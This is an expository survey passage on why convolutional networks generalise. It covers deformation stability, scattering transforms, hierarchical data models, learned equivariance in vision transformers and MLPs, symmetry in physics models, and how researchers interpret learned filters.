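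Pooling over 3×3 positions gives each part nine allowed positions. A second-layer filter that combines 16 such parts responds equally to all 9¹⁶ arrangements, even if only one of them appeared in training. Deep networks can repeat this step, so that one pair of layers lets the edges of an eye move slightly, the next lets the eye move within the face, and a later one lets the face move relative to the body.

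Local pooling can discard a part's exact position only if the same filter detects that part everywhere in the pooling window. Tolerance to moving parts therefore depends on weight sharing, but only over short distances. It also depends on small filters and several layers, which translation equivariance does not imply.

### Stability to deformation

A deformation moves the content at each position u in an image by a displacement τ(u), which can vary with u. If τ is the same everywhere, the deformation is an ordinary shift. A classifier should not ignore deformations altogether, because bending a straight stroke near its top turns a 1 into a 7. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), Joan Bruna and Stéphane Mallat therefore asked for stability instead of invariance, meaning that a small deformation should change a network's internal description of an image only slightly.

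Mallat had made this precise in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). If Φ(x) is the description of an image x, and x_τ is the deformed image, the condition is

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ (max |∇τ| + max |Hτ|).

Here ∇τ measures how fast the displacement changes from place to place, Hτ measures how fast that rate changes, and C is a constant. When the whole image shifts, ∇τ and Hτ are both zero, so the description must not change at all. The condition therefore includes translation invariance but is much stronger.

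A description of a signal can be perfectly invariant to shifts and still change a lot when the signal is slightly deformed. One example is a description that records how strongly each wave is present in the signal and ignores where the wave's peaks are. If the signal is stretched by 1%, a wave that had 10 cycles now has about 9.9 in the same space, which is nearly the same wave. But a wave that had 500 cycles now has about 495, which is a different wave, so this part of the description changes completely.

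Mallat's scattering transform avoids the problem by using wavelets, which are short wave patterns of several sizes and orientations. A short, fast wavelet responds to a wide band of frequencies, so 495 and 500 cycles produce almost the same response. The transform convolves the image with each wavelet, takes absolute values and averages them over a neighbourhood. Averaging loses the finer variations in the responses, so a second layer recovers some of them by applying wavelets to the absolute values before averaging. The transform is therefore a convolutional network with fixed filters, and Mallat proved that it satisfies the stability condition.

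*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports good results with two layers of fixed wavelet filters on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two collections of object photographs. Adding a third layer of wavelets did not reduce the error, which suggests that deeper filters have to be learned.

According to *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022), the guarantee holds for displacements at least slightly smoother than those with one continuous derivative, but fails for rougher ones. *Deep convolutional neural networks based on the special affine Fourier transform* (2026) gives similar bounds for another convolutional design, but only for signals that change little when deformed. None of these theorems covers an ordinary network with learned filters.

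### How many examples can stability save?

Bietti and colleagues, whose kernel methods reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of up to d for shifts of a whole d-pixel signal, also calculated the reduction for local movements. They divided the signal into blocks of s pixels and let each block shift independently, wrapping around within itself. This gives s^(d/s) arrangements, and if the label is the same for all of them, the reduction factor approaches that number as the training set grows. For 1,000 pixels in blocks of ten, the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, compared with 1,000 for shifts of the whole signal.

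However, the guaranteed saving gets close to this limit only with an extremely large training set. Kernel methods learn polynomials of higher degree as the training set grows, and the saving depends on what fraction of the independent polynomials of degree k have the symmetry. For the blocks of ten, the formula for this fraction is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ plus a term that may shrink only as fast as k⁻⁴. Ignoring constants, that term falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only at a degree of about 10²⁵. Bietti and colleagues saw a mild form of this delay in an experiment with signals of 12 pixels. The benefit appeared later for blocks of two pixels than for blocks of six, even though the smaller blocks allow more arrangements (64 compared with 36).

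Parts of real images do not shift freely inside fixed blocks, and large enough movements change the label. Bietti and colleagues therefore also considered targets that are only stable, which they constructed by averaging a function over a set of small deformations. Their deformations are reorderings σ of the pixels that satisfy

|σ(u) − σ(u′) − (u − u′)| ≤ ε |u − u′|

for every pair of positions u and u′. The smallest ε that allows anything beyond plain shifts is 2, which lets two neighbouring pixels swap places or move up to three places apart. There are then at least 1.714^d reorderings, or about 2.5 × 10²³ for 100 pixels, compared with 100 shifts. The guaranteed saving is smaller than this number but also grows exponentially with d.

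This is the best theoretical reason to think that shifts of parts matter more than shifts of whole images. But Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their deformations resemble local shuffling more than smooth distortion. As with whole-signal shifts, the gain is also too small to make hard targets easy to learn.

Counting the arrangements that leave the label unchanged can also overstate the saving, as Mei and colleagues warned about counting shifted copies. In Mori and Weber's model with filters one position wide, six positions can be put in any of 720 orders without changing the label, but weight sharing saves only a factor of six.

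### Parts made of smaller parts

A network has to learn what the parts are before it can tolerate their movement. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied how many examples this takes, using artificial data from their random hierarchy model. Each class label generates a group of s high-level features, much as "dog" might generate a face and a body. Each of these generates s smaller features, and so on for L levels, producing an input of s^L symbols for the network to classify.

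Every label and feature has m alternative versions, called synonyms, and the model picks one at random each time. Different features never share a version, so the symbols determine the class. The rules that link features to their versions are chosen at random once and stay fixed for the whole task.

Deep networks learned such tasks from about

P = n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. With eight classes, eight synonyms, groups of two and three levels, each input has eight symbols, and there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. In a smaller version of the task, networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the input's length.

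Cagnetta and colleagues derived the formula from how easily a learner can recognise synonyms. Within any class, synonyms always occur equally often, whereas groups of symbols that stand for different features usually do not. With v different symbols, the relative size of these real differences is about √(mv/m^L), and random variation in P training examples adds noise of about √(n_c mv/P). The two are equal when P = n_c m^L. When they removed the differences between classes, convolutional networks performed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

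Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning CIFAR-10 takes roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses.

Weight sharing has little effect in this model, but the model's features never move. Deep fully connected networks also learned the task without exponentially many examples. In a simplified calculation with one step of gradient descent, sharing weights across positions weakened the real differences and the noise by the same factor, so it gave no advantage.

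### Parts that move

Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added movement by putting blanks between the features. Each feature now has a space of s₀ + 1 positions and can occupy any one of them, while the other s₀ stay blank. This happens at every level, so small features move within larger ones, which also move. Tomasini and Wyart trained convolutional and locally connected networks whose filters matched the groups in the data, and found that the number of examples needed followed these formulas:

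P(locally connected) ≈ C₀ · (s₀ + 1)^L · n_c · m^L

P(convolutional) ≈ C₁ · (s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L

C₁ is a constant, and C₀ grows roughly as s^(L/2).

If each feature in the earlier case (eight classes, eight synonyms, groups of two and three levels) has three possible positions (s₀ = 2), the input grows to 216 positions, of which only eight contain symbols. The 14 features across the three levels can be arranged in 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 ways.

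| Network | Factor due to movement | Examples, leaving out C₀ and C₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Either, no movement | 1 | 4,096 |
| Convolutional | 9 | 36,864 |
| Locally connected | 27 | 110,592 |

Although the features can be arranged in nearly five million ways, the networks need only 9 or 27 times as many examples. Both networks can learn each feature's movements separately, without seeing every combination of positions.

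In a locally connected network, each first-layer weight is always applied to the same position. That position contains a symbol in only one of every (s₀ + 1)^L inputs, or one in 27 here, so the network needs 27 times as many examples. A convolutional network applies each weight at many positions, so each weight receives symbols more often. As far as movement is concerned, the formulas predict that weight sharing does not reduce the number of examples needed with two levels, but reduces it by a factor of three with three levels and nine with four. However, the main experiments covered only two and three levels, and Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the convolutional factor is a square.

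Weight sharing can also help when features stay in place. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, the 2025 work in which locally connected networks fell behind at later stages of learning, uses a hierarchy without blanks. The task is to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the others. The theory in that work gives the number of examples needed to discover the hidden structure up to depth ℓ:

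without sharing what is learned across positions: v · m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

with sharing: v · m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − f)

Here f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible symbol groups that the rules allow. For 16 symbols, four synonyms and groups of two, both formulas give about 1,400 examples at depth one. At depth two, they give about 21,800 without sharing and 5,500 with it. At depth three, they give about 350,000 without sharing and 21,800 with it. Sharing reduces the number of examples needed because features close to the last symbol are the easiest to learn, and a convolutional network can apply the rules it learns there to the rest of the sequence. The measured errors of convolutional networks fell at the rate predicted with sharing.

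### Measuring stability in trained networks

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested whether networks trained on photographs tolerate deformation. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be undone.) They deformed images with random combinations of smooth waves that left the borders fixed and typically moved the content by about one pixel. They then compared the effect on the network's output f with the effect of random noise:

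R = (typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²) / (typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²)

Here τx is the deformed image, and the noise η changes the pixel values by as much as a typical deformation does. "Typical" means the median over test images and random changes. If R is 1, the network is as sensitive to deformation as to noise, and a smaller R means it is less sensitive to deformation than to noise.

Petrini and colleagues compared 15 network designs on CIFAR-10, including fully connected networks, the early convolutional network LeNet, and modern networks. The test error was close to 0.2√R, so an R of 0.25 corresponds to an error of about 10% and an R of 0.01 to about 2%. The table gives the correlation between the logarithm of the test error and the logarithm of each measure. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and the Tiny ImageNet pictures were reduced to 32×32 pixels.

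| Dataset | Sensitivity to deformation | Sensitivity to noise | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The near-perfect correlation on CIFAR-10 is the highest of the five. More accurate networks were also more sensitive to noise, and on CIFAR-10 noise sensitivity on its own tracked the error better than deformation sensitivity. A low R therefore does not always mean a network has become more stable to deformation in absolute terms. As the training set grew, sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others, while sensitivity to noise always rose.

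Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network has to change its output sharply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it sensitive to changes in its input in general. If it can ignore deformations, it needs fewer examples to locate that boundary.

Petrini and colleagues think their results are consistent with the failures under one-pixel shifts, because their deformations don't crop the image or make it unlike the training images.

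### Does stability come from training or from the design?

Before training, R was close to 1 for every design, including those with shared weights and pooling. Training on the full datasets usually lowered R to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks, but raised it in a fully connected network with four hidden layers. LeNet has convolutional layers and local pooling, yet it ended with an R of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and above 1 on the other datasets. So convolution and pooling are not enough to produce relative stability. Networks have to learn it, and some designs learn it much better than others.

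This learning takes data, since R began to fall on CIFAR-10 only after about 1,000 training images. For residual networks, R then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Data augmentation explains little of the fall, because an 18-layer residual network reached a similar R whether Petrini and colleagues trained it on original, shifted or deformed images.

Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, had already found that local pooling has little influence on how stable a trained network is to deformation. They trained similar networks with and without pooling between the convolutional layers. The pooled networks were more stable at the start, but training on ImageNet made them less stable, and both kinds ended up with nearly the same stability in every layer. On CIFAR-10, networks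 that used five different ways of reducing the size of the feature maps also ended up with similar stability.

A network without pooling layers can learn to pool by making its filters smoother, with similar weights at neighbouring positions. A 3×3 filter with nine equal weights, for example, computes a local average. Ruderman and colleagues found that smoother random filters made untrained networks more stable. They also created tasks in which each class consisted of deformed copies of a single handwritten digit, and the networks learned smoother filters when the deformations were stronger. When they trained networks on random labels instead, the smoothness depended mostly on the type of pooling, so the agreement between different designs comes from learning the real task.

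In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) separated this learned pooling across positions from a second mechanism, in which a network combines channels whose filters are altered versions of one another. Combining an edge detector with a slightly rotated copy, for example, can make the network tolerate small rotations. Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels of trained networks without changing any individual filter, which destroys useful combinations of channels but leaves pooling across positions intact. The reconnected networks lost only part of their relative stability, so both mechanisms contribute to it.

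A simpler task suggests why stability to deformation comes with sensitivity to noise. Each image has two white pixels, and the network has to tell whether they are closer together than a fixed distance. Trained networks solved this with nearly constant filters, which pool over a larger region at each layer. In a one-dimensional version with a stride of one, sensitivity to deformation falls as 1/A² and sensitivity to noise rises as A, where A is the effective size of the receptive field. Doubling A therefore cuts R, the ratio of the first to the second, to an eighth. The noise builds up because ReLU removes its negative values, so the remaining positive values cannot cancel out when the network adds them.

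### Is stability a cause of accuracy?

The correlation between R and test error does not show that stability makes networks accurate. The 15 designs also differ in depth, number of weights and other features, and some of the most accurate networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Petrini and colleagues did not vary a network's stability while keeping everything else the same.

Tomasini and Wyart's experiments on artificial data suggest that stability to movement and accuracy have a common cause. Networks became insensitive to the movement of features, became insensitive to the choice of synonym, and learned to classify correctly at about the same training-set size. This held for convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks, and for several standard designs. Versions of a feature that differ in position or synonym have the same statistical relation to the class, so a network that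 can detect this relation learns to treat them alike. Stability to movement could then be a by-product of learning the parts, and a network that became stable without learning them would not necessarily become more accurate.

If this explanation also holds for photographs, accurate networks should be as insensitive to synonyms as they are to movement. Testing this would require replacing small features of a photograph with equivalent ones, such as one fur texture with another, without moving anything. Tomasini and Wyart had no way to do this in 2024, but they suggested that diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, might make it possible.

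## Can networks without convolution learn equivariance and do as well?

Even convolutional networks have to learn to tolerate movement of an object's parts. If they can learn this from training, a network with no convolutional layers might also learn equivariance. Comparing the two is another test of the equivariance explanation. If the network without convolution does as well once it has enough training data, then built-in equivariance reduces the data needed but is not necessary for good generalisation.

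A network without convolution can match a convolutional network's final accuracy while needing far more data and computation, so whether it does as well depends on which of these is compared. A network that does as well may have become equivariant during training, in which case equivariance could still explain its success.

### What a vision transformer keeps and drops

The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues built it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) by applying the transformer, a language-processing design, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. It multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by the same weight matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that differs for each position.

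The layers that follow alternate between two operations. In self-attention, each patch collects information from all the others:

new z(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) V z(j)

Here z(j) is the vector of patch j, V is a matrix of weights, and a(i, j) is large if patches i and j are similar by a learned measure. The second operation passes each patch's vector separately through a small fully connected network. Both operations use the same weights for every patch.

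A vision transformer keeps weight sharing throughout. Its first step is a convolution with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16. It drops locality after that step because self-attention covers the whole image. It also has no local pooling or gradually growing receptive fields.

It also lacks exact translation equivariance. Most shifts change the contents of every patch, and only one shift in 256 moves the image by whole patches in both directions. The position embeddings break the symmetry even for those shifts. Without them, reordering the patches would only reorder the vectors. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed the embeddings from a vision transformer. This left the network with no information about how the patches were arranged, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 82.8% to 81.2%.

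Comparing transformers with convolutional networks therefore tests whether exact equivariance and small filters are necessary. It does not test whether weight sharing is.

### Large-scale pretraining

When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. The transformers became slightly more accurate with pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general collection of images before it trains on the target task. A transformer pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of 303 million labelled images, reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large residual network pretrained on the same images.

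The transformer's pretraining took 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 9,900 for the residual network. Differences in training methods may explain part of this gap. In a more controlled comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the computation that residual networks needed to reach the same accuracy.

Many researchers concluded that built-in structure helps a network when data is scarce and holds it back when data is plentiful. Later comparisons with better convolutional networks do not support the second claim. In one of them, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), modernised convolutional networks with large-scale pretraining matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster. Swin transformers themselves partly return to locality by restricting attention to small windows.

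In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many papers had compared transformers only with the original residual networks, a weak baseline. They pretrained a newer convolutional design, NFNet, on about four billion labelled images and compared it with published results for transformers pretrained on a three-billion-image version of the same collection.

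| Network | Pretraining (thousand TPU core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+, convolutional | 110 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14, transformer | 120 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14, transformer | 130 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14, transformer | 280 | 90.45 |

The computation figures for the transformers are estimates for the chip that NFNets suit best, so the small differences in the middle column mean little. When trained on billions of images, the two kinds of network were about equal in accuracy and computation. Smith and colleagues concluded that data and computation matter most for any sensibly designed network.

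### Removing locality as well

A vision transformer that cuts an image into patches still has some locality, because it processes the 256 pixels of each patch together. Nguyen and colleagues removed this too by treating every pixel as its own patch. The position embeddings start out random, so at first the network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. It still applies the same weights to every pixel.

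On CIFAR-100, a transformer that took single pixels as input reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for one of the same size that took 2×2 patches. On ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution, the largest pixel transformer reached 76.9% and its 2×2 counterpart 75.6%. The pixel transformer comes close to being a network with weight sharing but no locality, a case that Neyshabur's experiments had not included.

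A second experiment suggests that weight sharing is harder to give up. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every ImageNet photograph in the same way before cutting it into 16×16 patches. Moving nearly all the pixels reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 57.6%. They suggest that scrambling destroys locality and also makes weight sharing less useful, because each patch now contains pixels from a different set of scattered places and weights that suit one patch no longer suit the next.

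The pixel transformer gains accuracy but needs far more computation. Halving the width of the patches gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many pairs for self-attention to compare. The extra computation may itself explain the higher accuracy, since the models being compared differed in computation despite having the same number of weights. For a full 224×224 photograph, going from 16×16 patches to single pixels would multiply the number of pairs by 65,536. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard patches as a useful way to trade some accuracy for speed. They did not compare pixel transformers with convolutional networks.

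### Removing weight sharing too

The strictest test uses a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks with modern methods on images reduced to 64×64 pixels where necessary. They augmented the data with random flips, random crops and blends of two images. For pretraining, they used about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

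| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pretraining without augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| Fully connected, pretraining with augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| Deeper fully connected, pretraining with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
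| 18-layer residual network, augmentation, no pretraining | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the deeper fully connected network slightly outperformed the residual network, but it had trained on 240 times as many images. The comparison also favours the fully connected network because the residual network had no pretraining. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore possible without equivariance, but it requires far more data.

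Data alone was not enough either. Pretraining on 12 million images without augmentation gave a lower score on CIFAR-10 than training with augmentation on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bachmann and colleagues found that augmentation also made the network's learned weights more local.

On ImageNet, the fully connected network remained far behind. Part of the gap comes from resolution, since the residual network used full-sized photographs. The position of objects also matters. Averaging predictions over 100 crops, which makes a network less dependent on where an object is, raised accuracy by 8.2 points on ImageNet but by only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to objects being centred in CIFAR-10 but often off-centre in ImageNet.

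Computation was less of an obstacle. An epoch of pretraining for the deeper network took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, so 800 epochs took roughly 100 hours. Bachmann and colleagues found that, to make the best use of more computation, the number of examples should grow as the 0.65th power of computation and the number of weights as the 0.35th. With ten times as much computation, the best choice is therefore about 4.5 times as many examples but only 2.2 times as many weights. Earlier work on transformers trained on language had found that the two should grow equally, but the fully connected network needs extra examples to learn what other designs have built in.

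### Measuring learned equivariance

Matching accuracies do not reveal whether a transformer has become equivariant. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured this directly. Take an image x, shift it by a distance t, apply the network f, and shift the output back. If f is equivariant, the result is the same for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes when the shift begins:

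Lf(x) = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

Here Tₜ is a shift by t, which can be a fraction of a pixel. A class score has no position, so it doesn't need to be shifted back. The equivariance error is the average squared size of Lf(x) over many images, divided by the number of outputs.

The Lie derivative of a function that outputs the brightness at one fixed point is minus the slope of the image there, because moving the image brings neighbouring brightness values to that point. The Lie derivative of the average brightness of a wrap-around image is zero.

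The derivative also makes it possible to trace errors to individual layers. If a network applies h and then f, the chain rule gives

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the error that f adds, and the second is the error from h after f has amplified or reduced it. In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to strides and nonlinear functions, the same sources of aliasing that make these networks fail under small shifts. In transformers, the largest single source was the initial cutting into patches.

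They then compared 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate networks had smaller equivariance errors. Among networks of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in equivariance error between convolutional networks, vision transformers and mixers, which replace self-attention with fully connected layers that combine the patches. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. The trends were similar for larger shifts, up to ten pixels.

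Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, had found much the same with a different measure and only two designs. They compared a network's internal representation of an image before and after a shift. A trained vision transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than an 18-layer residual network. Training on ImageNet made both more invariant. Most of the increase came from the photographs themselves, and augmentation added a little.

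Built-in equivariance is thus a poor predictor of how equivariant a trained network will be. The correlation across 410 networks cannot establish whether low equivariance error causes high accuracy, because larger networks, more data and better training improved both. One improved training method reduced equivariance error about as much as Zhang's blur did, even though its main ingredients, blending images and pasting parts of one into another, have no obvious connection with shifts. Equivariance might be a by-product of learning to recognise objects well, as Tomasini and Wyart's experiments suggest for stability to moving parts.

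Learned equivariance is also less reliable on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. The errors grew about as much in convolutional networks as in transformers.

### What random crops teach

Standard ImageNet training uses random resized crops, which vary both the position and the size of objects. To find out which variation matters, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with different parts of the cropping procedure.

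| Change to training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.49 |
| Centred crop of random size | 67.84 |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.93 |
| Shift of up to 30% | 69.14 |
| Shift of up to 30%, then centred crop of random size | 69.30 |
| Random resized crop | 70.05 |

Shifts alone recovered 5.65 of the 6.56 points gained by the full procedure, and adding changes of size brought almost no further gain. Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that random cropping helps mainly through translation. However, a crop that varied only size and one that varied only position gave nearly equal gains, so the evidence is less one-sided than their conclusion suggests. The position-only crop allows movements of at most 16 pixels either way along the shorter side of the image, whereas a 30% shift allows about 77, so the benefit may depend on large shifts.

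A convolutional network gains a lot from training on shifted images, even though its layers are already approximately equivariant. Shifting a photograph also cuts off part of the scene, so the network may be learning to recognise objects from incomplete views, which equivariance does not provide.

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, avoided this problem by placing each CIFAR image in the middle of a larger frame filled with the average colour of the training images. In testing, the image could move by up to eight pixels in each direction without being cut off. The networks were an 18-layer residual network, a vision transformer called CaiT, and ResMLP, which combines image patches through ordinary learned weights instead of attention.

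The table gives accuracy in per cent on centred test images. Basic augmentation consists of flips and crops that move the image by up to four pixels. Strong augmentation adds random distortions, erased rectangles and blended images.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10: residual | CIFAR-10: CaiT | CIFAR-10: ResMLP | CIFAR-100: residual | CIFAR-100: CaiT | CIFAR-100: ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.85 | 77.58 | 79.99 | 67.62 | 43.43 | 52.79 |
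| Basic | 96.10 | 87.69 | 87.73 | 78.68 | 57.62 | 60.52 |
| Strong, without shifts | 96.35 | 95.09 | 91.90 | 74.56 | 77.74 | 65.43 |
| Strong, with shifts | 97.74 | 97.25 | 96.03 | 82.98 | 82.46 | 78.63 |

Without augmentation, the transformer was 13 points behind the residual network on CIFAR-10. The strongest augmentation narrowed the gap to half a point with the same 50,000 training photographs. So transformers can nearly match convolution on a small task without hundreds of millions of images, if they train on enough altered copies. This training took 1,600 epochs, so using fewer photographs did not save computation.

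Shifting the test images also affected the networks differently. Without augmentation, the convolutional networks lost about 10% of their accuracy at worst, while the others lost 30% to 50%. Training with small crops reduced these losses more than the size of the crops would suggest. After basic augmentation, a residual network with a different normalisation method scored 95.96% at the best position and 95.63% at the worst, although the test shifts were up to twice as large as those in training. Single-pixel crops were enough to make the residual networks robust, while the transformer and ResMLP continued to benefit from larger ones.

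This extrapolation had limits. Gunasekar trained networks on Tiny ImageNet with strong augmentation and shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, and measured each test shift as the sum of its horizontal and vertical parts. The convolutional networks remained robust over the whole range tested, up to 32 pixels, while CaiT remained robust up to about 20 and ResMLP up to about 14.

The third row of the table is the most informative about equivariance. Strong augmentation without shifts raised the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.5 points, to within 1.3 points of the residual network's, and made it more accurate than the residual network on CIFAR-100. Yet Gunasekar found that this training did little to make the transformer robust to shifts. Its accuracy on centred images therefore cannot have come mainly from learning translation invariance. This is evidence against the strong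 form of the explanation, at least for datasets in which objects stay near the centre. It is not evidence against weight sharing, because the transformer also shares weights.

### Exact symmetry in physics

Many physics problems besides lattice field theory have exact symmetries, and researchers have used these problems to study what happens as training data and computation increase. These experiments mainly concern rotations, and none uses photographs.

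In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to reconstruct the fine detail of a turbulent channel flow from a coarse version. The laws of fluid motion are the same in every orientation, so rotating the input should rotate the output in the same way. They measured how far each network departed from this, its equivariance error, for the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Among networks trained on different data, those with lower equivariance error generally also had lower reconstruction error on later moments of the same flow, on another part of the channel and on a faster, more turbulent flow.

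The table shows one of these tests, in which networks trained on the middle of the channel had to reconstruct the flow near its wall. Both errors are in thousandths of the flow's average speed.

| Network | Equivariance error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary, rotated training examples | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Exactly equivariant to the 24 rotations | 0.03 | 5.5 |

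The exactly equivariant network had about a seventh as many weights as the ordinary one and took about as long to train. But most of the improvement in accuracy came from rotating the training examples, which removed less than half of the equivariance error. Removing nearly all the rest improved accuracy only a little further. Repairs to convolutional image classifiers followed the same pattern when the training images included shifts.

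McConkey and colleagues also found that networks became more equivariant as the training set grew, even without rotated copies of the examples. Eddies in a turbulent flow already point in many directions, so networks can learn the symmetry from the data. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel, where the flow depends less on direction than it does near the wall.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of data and computation separately. They trained networks to predict how colliding rigid objects move, a task with exact symmetry under rotations, reflections and translations, and compared an ordinary transformer with one that had this symmetry built in. At a fixed computing budget, the equivariant transformer needed far less data. Training the ordinary transformer on randomly moved and rotated copies of the examples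 closed the gap, but only after thousands of passes through a small training set.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer was still more accurate for the same computation. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, the lowest achievable errors were approximately

E(ordinary) = 1.03 / C^0.268

E(equivariant) = 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ operations, these formulas give the equivariant network about half the error of the ordinary transformer. The transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The two exponents are too close to distinguish statistically, so the advantage was roughly a constant factor over the range tested. However, Brehmer and colleagues calculated the number of operations theoretically, and two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, so slower software for the equivariant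 network could cancel most of its advantage.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Networks with more elaborate built-in rotational symmetry had an advantage that grew with scale, because their error fell faster as computation increased, whether computation was measured in operations or in hours.

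Equivariance may not be the only cause of the steeper fall, because the networks also differed in how they combined information from neighbouring atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh obtained a steeper fall within a design that was already equivariant by letting the network represent more complicated geometric quantities. The comparison also provides little evidence about translation, because even the network without built-in rotational symmetry took the atoms' relative positions as its input, and these do not change when the whole molecule shifts.

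## What do the filters learn?

Building a symmetry into a network determines how its responses move when the input moves, but not which patterns produce those responses. A convolutional network with random filters is just as equivariant as a trained one. To explain why trained networks recognise new photographs, we therefore also need to know what their filters detect and whether weight sharing influences what they detect.

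### How to study a filter

The simplest way to see what a filter has learned is to display its weights as a small picture. This works in the first layer, where each weight multiplies an amount of red, green or blue. In later layers, the weights multiply the responses of other filters, often hundreds of them, so a picture of the weights means little by itself.

For later layers, researchers can collect the images that produce a filter's strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, added a way to find which part of each image causes the response. Using a network much like AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, they kept a single response in one layer and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then worked backwards to the pixels, at each step returning every maximum to the position that max pooling had taken it from, applying ReLU,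 and using the layer's filters in reverse. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the nine images with the strongest responses seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

Feature visualisation needs no photograph. It adjusts the pixels of an artificial image by gradient descent until the filter responds as strongly as possible.

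Each of these methods can mislead. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The unit responds to curves, but many of the images that excite it most are of clocks, so those images alone could suggest that it detects clocks. Feature visualisation shows only the most extreme stimulus. A unit could also respond weakly to something quite different, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) adds that the interpretation is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

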